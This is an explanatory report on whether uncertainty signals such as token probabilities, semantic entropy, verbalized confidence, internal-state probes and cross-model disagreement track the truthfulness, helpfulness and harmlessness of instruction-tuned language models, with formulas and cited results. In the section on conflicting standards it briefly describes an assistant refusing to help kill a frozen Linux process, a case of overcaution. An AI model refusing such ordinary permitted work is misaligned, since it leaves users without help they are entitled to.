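# Do uncertainty signals track response quality in instruction-tuned language models?

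## What uncertainty signals and response quality are

A large language model is a program that writes text by assigning probabilities to the possible next words and picking among them. Nearly all the probability may be on one continuation, or it may be spread over hundreds. An uncertainty signal is a number, computed from these probabilities or from some other trace of the model's behaviour, that should rise as the model becomes less sure. Response quality means how truthful, helpful or harmless a response is. Developers would like to use the signal to judge quality because it usually costs far less than having a person check the response. Whether this works for instruction-tuned models, the kind behind chat assistants, has to be tested, and the answer differs for each sort of quality.

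### From next-token probabilities to a response

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and whatever it has written so far, the network computes one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one. The program draws a token from this distribution (or simply takes the likeliest), appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, write one such step as $y_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, where $x$ is the prompt and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The loop stops when the model produces a token that marks the end. Multiplying the steps gives the probability of a whole response of $T$ tokens:

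$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Liu and colleagues illustrate the randomness with a model that may answer one question with "It's Paris", "Paris" or "London". Suppose the first token is "Paris" with probability 0.60, "It's" with 0.35 and "London" with 0.05, and that "Paris" follows "It's" with probability 0.98. The model then answers "London" in one run in twenty, on average. It answers "Paris" with probability 0.60 and "It's Paris" with probability of about 0.34, so the correct answer has a total probability of about 0.94, split between two wordings.

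Uncertainty signals can come from token probabilities, but also from disagreement among repeated samples, the confidence a model states in words, and the activations inside the network.

### What each tuning stage rewards

Pretraining is the first stage of training and produces a base model. The model learns to give high probability to the token that actually comes next at each position in the training text. Wagner and Abend (2025) call this distribution estimation in *Express Your Doubts*. An ideal base model would give each continuation the probability it has in the training text, even if the continuation is a popular falsehood.

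Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows pretraining. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The loss is the same as in pretraining. It rewards the model for giving high probability to the contractor's words and doesn't directly reward an equally good answer worded differently.

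Preference training replaces imitation with comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the motive: for properties such as tone, politeness and harmlessness, nobody can easily write down a single correct response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt, four to nine of them in InstructGPT. A second network, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the preferred one comes out higher. Its loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is the score, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\sigma$ the logistic function. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model $\pi$ to raise the average of

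$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second term charges the model for drifting away from its fine-tuned starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price. This trade-off has an exact solution, which training only approaches:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) builds on this mapping between rewards and probabilities. Its method, DPO, trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

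Preference training shifts the probabilities that many uncertainty signals use toward what the graders liked. Whether a response is true affects this shift only where the graders noticed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these methods, says that preference training "shapes taste well and correctness poorly".

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of a judge to score responses. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) introduced it as the last stage of an open training recipe. The model receives a constant reward if its output passes the program's check and no reward otherwise. The tasks were mathematics problems with known answers and instructions that a script can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. A lucky guess receives the same reward as a sound derivation. The reward also does not favor keeping probability spread out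 on problems the model usually gets wrong.

The order of post-training stages varies between developers. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and then RLVR for the open model OLMo 2, but SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage for Apertus 1.5. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses RLVR instead of RLHF because every training prompt has a programmatic check and a learned reward model would add noise. Training can also differ between models in a single release. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, derive a reasoning model, a chat model and a set of models trained with reinforcement learning alone from one base model. The chat model's supervised stage starts from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, which had already been trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces, according to *Where does output diversity collapse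 in post-training?* (2026). "Instruction-tuned" therefore covers various training procedures, and a result about one model's probabilities may not hold for another.

### Helpful, harmless and truthful

The usual standards for an assistant are that it be helpful, honest and harmless. They come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). A helpful assistant attempts the task concisely and asks for details it lacks. A harmless one avoids offence and discrimination, and politely refuses to aid dangerous acts. An honest one gives accurate information and is also calibrated, meaning it should be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence.

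Ouyang and colleagues kept the first two and measured truthfulness instead of honesty. To judge honesty, they would have had to compare a model's output with what it "believes", and they saw no way to determine that. They could judge truthfulness by comparing the output with the facts. The substitution also suits this report, because if quality already included well-stated uncertainty, testing whether uncertainty tracks quality would be partly circular.

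Their instructions to graders give working definitions:

- **Helpful:** the output follows the user's intention and helps to solve the task, which includes answering the question the user meant to ask and not rambling.
- **Truthful:** the output contains accurate information and does not mislead. A summary must not add details that the source lacks.
- **Harmless:** the output causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property, the environment or institutions that people depend on.

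Harm was the hardest aspect of quality to grade. Ouyang and colleagues first asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class.

The three standards can conflict when applied to the same response. Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen process on a Linux computer, and the assistant replies that it cannot assist with killing. The reply is harmless and makes no false claim about Linux, but it doesn't help the user. Ouyang and colleagues foresaw the risk that a model taught to refuse might also refuse innocuous requests. If the user instead asked for help building a bomb, accurate instructions would be truthful and helpful to the user but harmful to others. Which response is rated higher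 depends on the grader's priorities. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first while labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

Training can also pull the standards apart on average. Lambert and colleagues report scores for their 8-billion-parameter model after each stage:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate in chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
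| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |

DPO nearly tripled the chat win rate, while safety fell by six points and factual recall did not change. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, also found a conflict between helpfulness and truthfulness within supervised tuning. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long answers full of niche knowledge, then added LIMA, an existing dataset meant to make models more helpful. On prompts for biographies, the helpfulness score rose from 15.6 to 26.3, while the share of claims confirmed by a fact-checking system fell from 50.2% to 46.8%. The helpfulness judge was instructed to ignore truth, so the two results can be separated in a way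 that a single "quality" score would not allow.

### Likely text and good text

A probability over words measures how likely a text is, while quality depends on what the text states or the effects it has. Any link between the two has to be shown, and there are reasons to expect them to diverge.

Older work found that even readability doesn't always track probability. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, had people rate stories and summaries from models without instruction tuning. The best-rated texts had a log-probability close to the model's average, while the worst-rated ones tended to be much more probable. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) reports a milder mismatch, with likelihood a decent proxy for the quality of a reply except at the extreme high end, where text collapsed into repetition.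 Only the summaries were rated for accuracy, among other qualities, and neither study rated harm.

Wagner and Abend make a more basic objection for tuned models, which is that the probability of producing an answer was never meant to equal the probability that the answer is correct. If a coin favours heads, a base model completing a sentence about the toss reproduces how often people write "heads", which may differ from how often the coin lands heads. (Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.) A model trained to give the best answer should say "heads" every time, since that maximizes accuracy, so its probability for "heads" is 1 however strongly the coin favours heads. Similarly, if the best available guess at an obscure person's date of birth has a 30% chance of being right, such a model should still give that date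 on every run. On this view, the familiar finding that tuned models are overconfident rests on a category error, because it treats the probability of producing an answer as an estimate of whether the answer is correct.

The argument is a good reason not to read the raw number as the chance that a response is right, but a weaker reason not to rank responses by it. Real models don't put all their probability on one answer, and they may still spread it more widely where they tend to be wrong, though this has to be measured.

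The formula for preference training points the same way. Taking logarithms,

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Only the middle term reflects quality, as the graders judged it. The first term carries over all of the earlier model's bias toward common wording. The last term is the same for all responses to one prompt but differs between prompts, so comparing responses across prompts mixes reward with a quantity unrelated to each response's quality.

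Liu and colleagues define uncertainty estimation as learning a function $g(x,y)$ that predicts the expected quality score of a response without seeing the reference answer. A signal such as average token probability is not guaranteed to achieve this goal, so we need to test whether worse responses get higher uncertainty, and how reliably, for a given model, set of prompts and quality label. Discrimination and calibration also need separate checks. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks bad responses above good ones in uncertainty, and calibration is how closely a confidence figure matches the share of responses that are right.

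### Missing knowledge and many acceptable answers

A model asked ten times for an obscure chemist's date of birth may give ten different dates, at most one of which is right. If it is asked ten times for a name for a new bakery, it may also give ten different answers, but all of them may be fine.

Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic. It comes from information the model lacks, and more training data or a document search could reduce it. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) lists niche technical knowledge and events after the end of training as typical causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task itself. A question may be ambiguous, a story can continue in many ways, and one fact can be phrased in many ways. As *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out, a model can know the answer and still produce several valid responses. Some signals group responses by meaning,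 which removes the variation in phrasing but not the variation in the bakery example, where each name is a different answer.

This matters for assistants because most of what people ask them is open-ended. In the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers, free generation made up 45.6% and brainstorming 11.2%, while question answering made up 15%. A signal tested on trivia questions, where spread mostly means missing knowledge, is applied to a different mix of the two kinds of uncertainty in use. The two-way split is also rough (*The Origins of Stochasticity* calls it "too crude"), since a vague question about an obscure subject produces both kinds at once and the model's output doesn't show which is which.

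Errors also occur without either kind of uncertainty. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it with little variation, and a model that has correctly learned a dangerous recipe will repeat that with little variation too. The second model has no gap in knowledge for a signal to detect.

### What a reliable link would be used for

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. One model's confidence drops on its wrong answers, so a user can find them, while the other's confidence is the same whether its answers are right or wrong.

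The simplest way to use an uncertainty signal is to withhold a response when uncertainty is high. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* that abstaining makes a system safer but less helpful. The system can also pass the case to a person, ask the user what they meant, or call a search tool. The right choice depends on the kind of uncertainty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend retrieval or further training when the model lacks knowledge, and abstention when the uncertainty is irreducible. Abstention is reasonable for a question nobody can interpret, but plainly wrong for the bakery request, where the model should just offer a name. Software agents act on a model's output with no reader in between, so the signal may be the only thing that stops an early error from affecting later steps.

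A system can also show the response and attach a warning. Wu and colleagues tuned their models to end each answer with a list of the claims they were unsure of, then checked the lists against the facts. They averaged the share of false claims that the list included and the share of true claims that it omitted, so chance would score 50%. Their models scored between 50.5% and 54.7%. The underlying uncertainty score reached only about 62%, even with the best threshold chosen after the fact.

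Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anyone who wants to withhold, escalate or flag these models' responses based on uncertainty has to measure for themselves how well it tracks response quality.

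## Computing an uncertainty signal for a response

The uncertainty signals someone can compute depend on how much of the model they can see. Every user sees the text of a response. Some interfaces also return the probability of each token, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its internal states. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) calls a method black-box if it needs only generated text, and white-box if it needs probabilities, internal states or the model itself. Most of the scores below rise with uncertainty. Confidence scores fall, but subtracting them from one makes them comparable with the rest.

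### From the probabilities of one response

The cheapest signals reuse numbers that the model computed while writing. The negative log-likelihood of a response $y$ with $T$ tokens is

$$\text{NLL}(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Take a four-token answer whose tokens had probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. Their product is 0.324, so the negative log-likelihood is 1.13 nats (the nat is the unit that comes with natural logarithms). The score $1 - p(y \mid x)$, which Vashurin and colleagues use as their simplest baseline, ranks responses in the same order. Each further token adds to the sum, so long responses tend to look uncertain merely because they are long.

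Perplexity averages over the tokens before undoing the logarithm:

$$\text{PPL}(x,y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\text{NLL}(x,y)}{T}\right)$$

The four-token answer has a perplexity of $e^{0.28} \approx 1.33$. The model's average uncertainty at each step was about the same as in a choice among 1.33 equally likely tokens.

Both scores use only the probability of the token that the model chose. Mean token entropy uses the whole distribution over the vocabulary $V$ at each position:

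$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \text{MTE}(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

In the earlier example, the first token was "Paris", "It's" or "London" with probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, so the entropy at that position is 0.82 nats. If an interface returns only the few most likely tokens, the entropy can be approximated from their probabilities.

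Published formulas need checking before use. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives an entropy formula that includes only the chosen token's term, $-p \log p$, at each position. This term doesn't rise steadily as the token becomes less likely. A token with probability 0.01 contributes 0.05, less than the 0.09 contributed by a token with probability 0.9. The paper's formula for sequence probability also has a minus sign that makes it give the inverse of the probability.

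Single-response scores can also apply to part of a response. To score one claim in a biography, Vashurin and colleagues multiply the probabilities of that claim's tokens only. They also include claim-conditioned probability, which swaps individual tokens for alternatives from the model's predicted distribution and checks whether the claim's meaning changes. This method is meant to exclude uncertainty about wording, which all the simpler scores include. In the example above, much of the 0.82 nats comes from the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

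### From several samples

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole responses. Nobody can list every possible response, so Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, draw $N$ samples $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and average their negative log-likelihoods:

$$\text{PE}(x) \approx \frac{\text{NLL}(x,s_1) + \dots + \text{NLL}(x,s_N)}{N}$$

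The result is a single score for each prompt, so a good and a bad response to the same prompt get the same score. Two wordings of the same answer also still count as different outcomes.

Semantic entropy removes the variation in wording by grouping the samples by meaning first. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it from ten samples per question. The procedure runs as follows:

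1. Sample $N$ responses to the same prompt, with random sampling switched on.
2. Put the first response in a cluster of its own. Compare each later response with one member of every existing cluster, and ask an entailment model (a model that judges whether one statement follows from another) whether each of the two implies the other. If both do, the response joins that cluster. If it matches no cluster, it starts a new one.
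3. Give each cluster $C_k$ a probability $p_k$. The standard version adds up the probabilities of the responses in the cluster. The discrete version needs only text and uses the share of samples, $p_k = |C_k|/N$.
4. Compute the entropy of the $M$ clusters:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \log p_k$$

Suppose ten samples split into three meanings, with six, three and one in each. The discrete semantic entropy is

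$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

Ten samples give the largest possible value, $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, when no two agree. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which here would be 0.39.

If all ten samples share one meaning, then $p_1 = 1$ and the entropy is 0. This shows only that the samples agreed under one prompt, one sampling setting and one entailment model, and they may still be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and say it does not help with errors a model has learned consistently. A tuned model may also repeat the same answer on every run, whether or not that answer is right. Ten refusals in different words would also have an entropy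 of 0.

Ten samples can also miss a model's less frequent answers. A model that gives a different answer one time in ten will still produce ten matching answers in about 35% of trials ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). If half the prompts in a test score zero, the signal cannot rank those prompts against each other.

Different papers use the same name for different quantities. Tomani and colleagues average $-\log p_k$ over the clusters without weighting by $p_k$, which gives 1.34 instead of 0.90 for the 6–3–1 split. A threshold from one paper therefore may not be valid for another, even with the same model.

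Clustering is another source of error. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat when BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the mutual entailment rule put them in separate clusters and the question looked uncertain. The same samples can also form different clusters under a different entailment model, so a report of semantic entropy should name the model. *OpenHalDet* (2026), another benchmark, kept the clustering rule but replaced the usual DeBERTa entailment model with a RoBERTa one because DeBERTa would not run in its software environment.

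Some methods avoid hard clusters. They compute a similarity $s(s_i, s_j)$ between 0 and 1 for every pair of samples and summarize the resulting table. One such summary, the degree-matrix score, is one minus the average similarity:

$$D(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s(s_i, s_j)$$

If two answers have similarity 1 when they share a meaning and 0 when they don't, the 6–3–1 split gives $1 - (36 + 9 + 1)/100 = 0.54$. With a graded similarity score, the two BSkyB answers could count as nearly the same.

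Long responses take more steps to score, because two accurate biographies of one person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers computed semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim, then averaged it across the claim's questions. Checking one paragraph this way can take dozens of queries.

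Even for short answers, the method requires $N$ generations plus the comparisons between them. Ten samples need nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, with up to two entailment judgments per comparison. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) treats this computation as the method's main obstacle and proposes a Bayesian estimator to reduce it.

### From what the model reports about itself

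Verbalized confidence is a score or phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is, so computing it requires only the model's text output. Heo and colleagues ask for a number from 0 to 9, and other researchers ask for a percentage. The request can be part of the original prompt, which adds a few tokens, or come in a second turn.

P(True) uses a token probability instead of a written number. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled an answer from a model, then asked the same model whether that answer was true or false. The signal is the probability the model assigns to "True" as its next token. They studied mostly base models, and found that self-evaluation improved when the prompt also included several other answers sampled from the model. Models tended to rate their own answers as plausible, and the alternatives gave them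 a basis for comparison.

The raw probability can be low simply because the model was about to write something other than one of the two options. Normalizing corrects for this:

$$\text{P(True)}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{p(\text{true})}{p(\text{true}) + p(\text{false})}$$

If "true" has probability 0.30, "false" has 0.10 and other ways of starting a reply have the remaining 0.60, the raw score is 0.30 and the normalized score is 0.75. Heo and colleagues adapted the question to ask whether a response follows its instructions. An evaluator could ask about harm instead, but would need to test whether the answer tracks harm.

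A response may also contain unprompted expressions of doubt. Tomani and colleagues count hedges from a fixed list, such as "perhaps" and "maybe", and call the total In-Dialogue Uncertainty. Counting takes little computation and works on any text, including old chat logs, but it doesn't capture how strong each hedge is or which claim it applies to.

### How well a model's words match its other signals

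If a model hedged exactly where its samples disagreed, a reader could get most of the value of sampling from one response. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, devised a score for this. They split a response into assertions $A_1, \dots, A_n$. A judge model rates the decisiveness of each one, $\text{dec}(A_i)$, meaning how probable the assertion would seem to someone going only by the wording. The confidence $\text{conf}(A_i)$ is the share of 20 further samples that do not contradict the assertion. Faithfulness is one minus the average gap:

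$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i) \right|$$

To compare models, they average $F$ over evenly spaced confidence levels. A model that always sounds certain then scores 0.5, because its decisiveness is always 1 and its confidence averages 0.5.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of this score to 16 models on ten datasets. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and they often answered with almost no hedging even when their samples disagreed. Averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62 with simple requests to express doubt, using the best of several requests for each model and dataset. The paper also tested longer system prompts, written by other language models, that described an assistant with a keen sense of its own certainty and gave examples of hedging language. On PopQA's factual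 questions, these prompts raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's from 0.53 to about 0.73.

These gains are hard to interpret because an uninformative model can score above 0.5. If a model gave every assertion a decisiveness of 0.5, the gap would average 0.25 over evenly spread confidence levels, and the score would be 0.75. A model can therefore score higher by hedging more everywhere, without getting better at choosing where to hedge. One of the paper's comparisons partly fits this interpretation. Prompts that kept the hedging examples but dropped the language about self-awareness still brought GPT-4o-mini to 0.68 or 0.69.

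A correlation is a more direct test, since uniform hedging cannot raise it. Across datasets, the rank correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence was not significantly different from zero in 14 of the 16 models. The exceptions were the base model Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.65, and Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning only, at 0.40. The authors did not report this correlation for their improved prompts.

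A model's uncertainty phrases could still be useful if the model used them consistently, even if human readers understood them differently. For example, "perhaps" might always go with 80% agreement among samples. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each phrase, they averaged the model's sampling confidence over the sentences that contained it, then used the average to predict confidence in new sentences. The predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model, on questions from the same dataset, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

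The phrases also had similar values, with a standard deviation within each dataset of only 8% to 29% of the mean. Liu and Cohan counted the absence of any hedge as one of the phrases. With it included, the rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, but did not change for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For most of these models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains.

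Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared phrases with correctness instead of with other samples. They compiled the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions from psychology studies, and scored each response by the average probability of the expressions it contained. They evaluated the score with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance level. AUROC was above 0.5 in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it was 0.41, meaning the wording tended to be more confident on wrong answers than on right ones.

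They then learned a value for each phrase from answers marked right or wrong, using 300 questions per dataset. On science questions, "very likely" in GPT-4o's answers received a value of 0.36, compared with 0.85 for people, and "almost certain" received 0.68, compared with 0.92. The fitted values raised the GSM8K result from 0.41 to about 0.6. Some of these values are probably unstable because rare phrases have few examples. Plain "likely", for instance, received a value of exactly zero. Still, a fixed human dictionary of hedges is a poor way to turn a model's words into numbers, and a better method requires labelled answers from the same kind of task.

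### From internal states

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes one such list $h$ and predicts whether the response is good:

$$\hat{q} = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and training fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to labelled responses. Heo and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from three layers of each model, using responses that a program had labelled by whether they followed their instructions. They trained on 70% of the responses and tested on the rest. The probes detected failures to follow instructions better than token probabilities or verbalized confidence did.

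Kadavath and colleagues train a classifier to predict, from the question alone, the probability that the model will answer correctly. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know". The training target is the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct. A system could use such a score to send a question elsewhere before generating a response.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids the expense of labeling responses as right or wrong by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single response. Sampling is needed only during training, so scoring a new response takes almost no extra computation. Because the probe learns to predict disagreement among samples, there is no reason to expect it to catch errors that the model repeats in every sample.

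All probes depend on the data used to train them. P(IK) classifiers trained on trivia could partly predict which mathematics and code questions a model would get right, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated on those questions. When Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar classifier on question sets it had not been trained on, its performance dropped. Vashurin and colleagues tested methods that measure how far a prompt's internal representation lies from examples of training data. Most did poorly, apart from a hybrid that also used token probabilities.

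### From other models

Repeated samples from one model cannot expose an error that the model makes every time, but a second model may answer differently. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, build a signal on this. They start from the degree-matrix score of the target model's own samples, which they call aleatoric uncertainty (AU). Then they compare the target's $n$ responses $r_k$ with the responses $r_j^{(i)}$ of $m$ comparison models:

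$$\text{TU} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s\big(r_k, r_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \text{EU} = \text{TU} - \text{AU}$$

TU is total uncertainty. EU, its epistemic part, is the disagreement between models beyond what the target's own variation explains. Suppose the target gives the same birth date every time, two of five comparison models always give that date, and the other three never do. AU is 0, but TU and EU are both 0.6.

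The experiments used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. The combined signal, TU, used two responses from each of the five models, and AU used ten responses from a single model, so both needed ten generations. TU had a higher average AUROC than AU on all ten tasks. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA (questions that require combining several documents), 0.14 on conversational questions and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. For GPT-4o on short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 0.53 to 0.58. Even among the 5% of responses with the lowest AU, which a user of self-consistency would trust most, wrong answers had noticeably higher EU than right ones.

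Disagreement between models is a poor uncertainty signal when many different answers are acceptable. Five models may write five good summaries of one article, and their differences would register as uncertainty. Gains were small on the mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, which the authors attribute to variety among valid answers. When used alone to decide which answers to withhold, EU did worse than AU on seven of the ten tasks, so it can supplement sampling but not replace it.

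The choice of comparison models also matters, because near-copies of the target would repeat its mistakes and much weaker models would disagree with its correct answers. Hamidieh told MIT News, in *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, that using models trained by different companies was the simplest solution and worked best. Those models may still share errors if they learned from the same web pages.

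### What a user of a closed model can compute

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private, so users can reach it only through a chat window or a programming interface. The table lists what is needed to compute each signal.

| Signal | Extra work per response | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood, perplexity | None | Probability of each chosen token |
| Mean token entropy | None | Full distribution at each position (the top few tokens give an approximation) |
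| Predictive entropy | Several samples | Probability of each chosen token |
| Discrete semantic entropy, degree-matrix score | Several samples and comparisons between them | Text |
| Verbalized confidence | A few tokens or a second turn | Text |
| Count of hedging words | None | Text |
| P(True) | One short query | Probability of the "true" token, and of "false" to normalize |
| Probe | A small calculation, after training on labelled examples | Internal states |
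| Cross-model disagreement | Samples from other models and comparisons | Text |

The signals that need only text work with any closed model that a user can query repeatedly. Probes can't be used on a closed model unless the developer offers them. Whether token probabilities are available depends on the provider, the model and the date. GPT-4 didn't return them when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so they developed the discrete version of semantic entropy, but GPT-4 did return them by the time the paper was published. Liu, Yona and colleagues could get them from GPT-4o-mini but not from Gemini 2.0 Flash. These cases are from 2024 and 2025, so anyone planning to use probabilities should check the current documentation for the exact model.

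If a model writes hidden reasoning before its answer, the probabilities of the visible answer are conditional on that reasoning. They don't reflect the chance that different reasoning would have led the model to another answer. Resampling both the reasoning and the answer accounts for that chance.

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests two ways to work around a closed model's missing probabilities. One is to estimate the distribution of the next token by generating many times. The other, which takes less compute, is to have an open model compute the entropy of the closed model's text. Vashurin and colleagues object to this kind of proxy scoring. They argue that the open model might have written something quite different, so its score partly measures the difference between the two models, and tests based on that score are biased.

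### What speaks for each family

Token probabilities take almost no extra computation and are hard to outperform on short answers. Vashurin and colleagues grouped the outputs of two base models by length and measured how well each signal ordered them by quality, with 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. Sequence probability scored 0.71 on outputs of one or two characters but 0.26 on outputs of more than 210 characters, while the degree-matrix score barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.63.

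Sampling is therefore worth the extra computation when responses are a sentence or longer. It also needs no training data and works through any interface. It helps little with prompts like the bakery request, which allow many good answers.

A model's own report of its confidence suits cases where sampling reveals little, such as multiple-choice questions, where the possible answers are few and short. Vashurin and colleagues found that verbalized confidence beat the sampling methods on these questions for GPT-4o-mini and two smaller instruction-tuned models, but that the sampling methods did better on trivia and conversational questions. How well P(True) works seems to depend on model size. It was usually no better than random in Vashurin and colleagues' base models of 7 and 12 billion parameters, whereas Kadavath and colleagues saw it improve steadily up to 52 billion. Tomani and colleagues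 found that hedging words did little to separate right answers from wrong ones but helped to identify questions that have no answer.

Probes are the only method here that an evaluator can train on the quality of interest, such as truth, helpfulness or harmlessness. They suit evaluators who have access to the model's weights and labelled responses similar to those in use. Cross-model disagreement needs neither, and it can flag a wrong answer that the target model gives every time, if the other models have not learned the same mistake.

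## Measuring how well a signal separates good responses from bad

Suppose a model answers ten questions, a grader marks each answer right or wrong, and an evaluator computes an uncertainty between 0 and 1 for each. From most to least uncertain, the results are:

| Uncertainty | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right |

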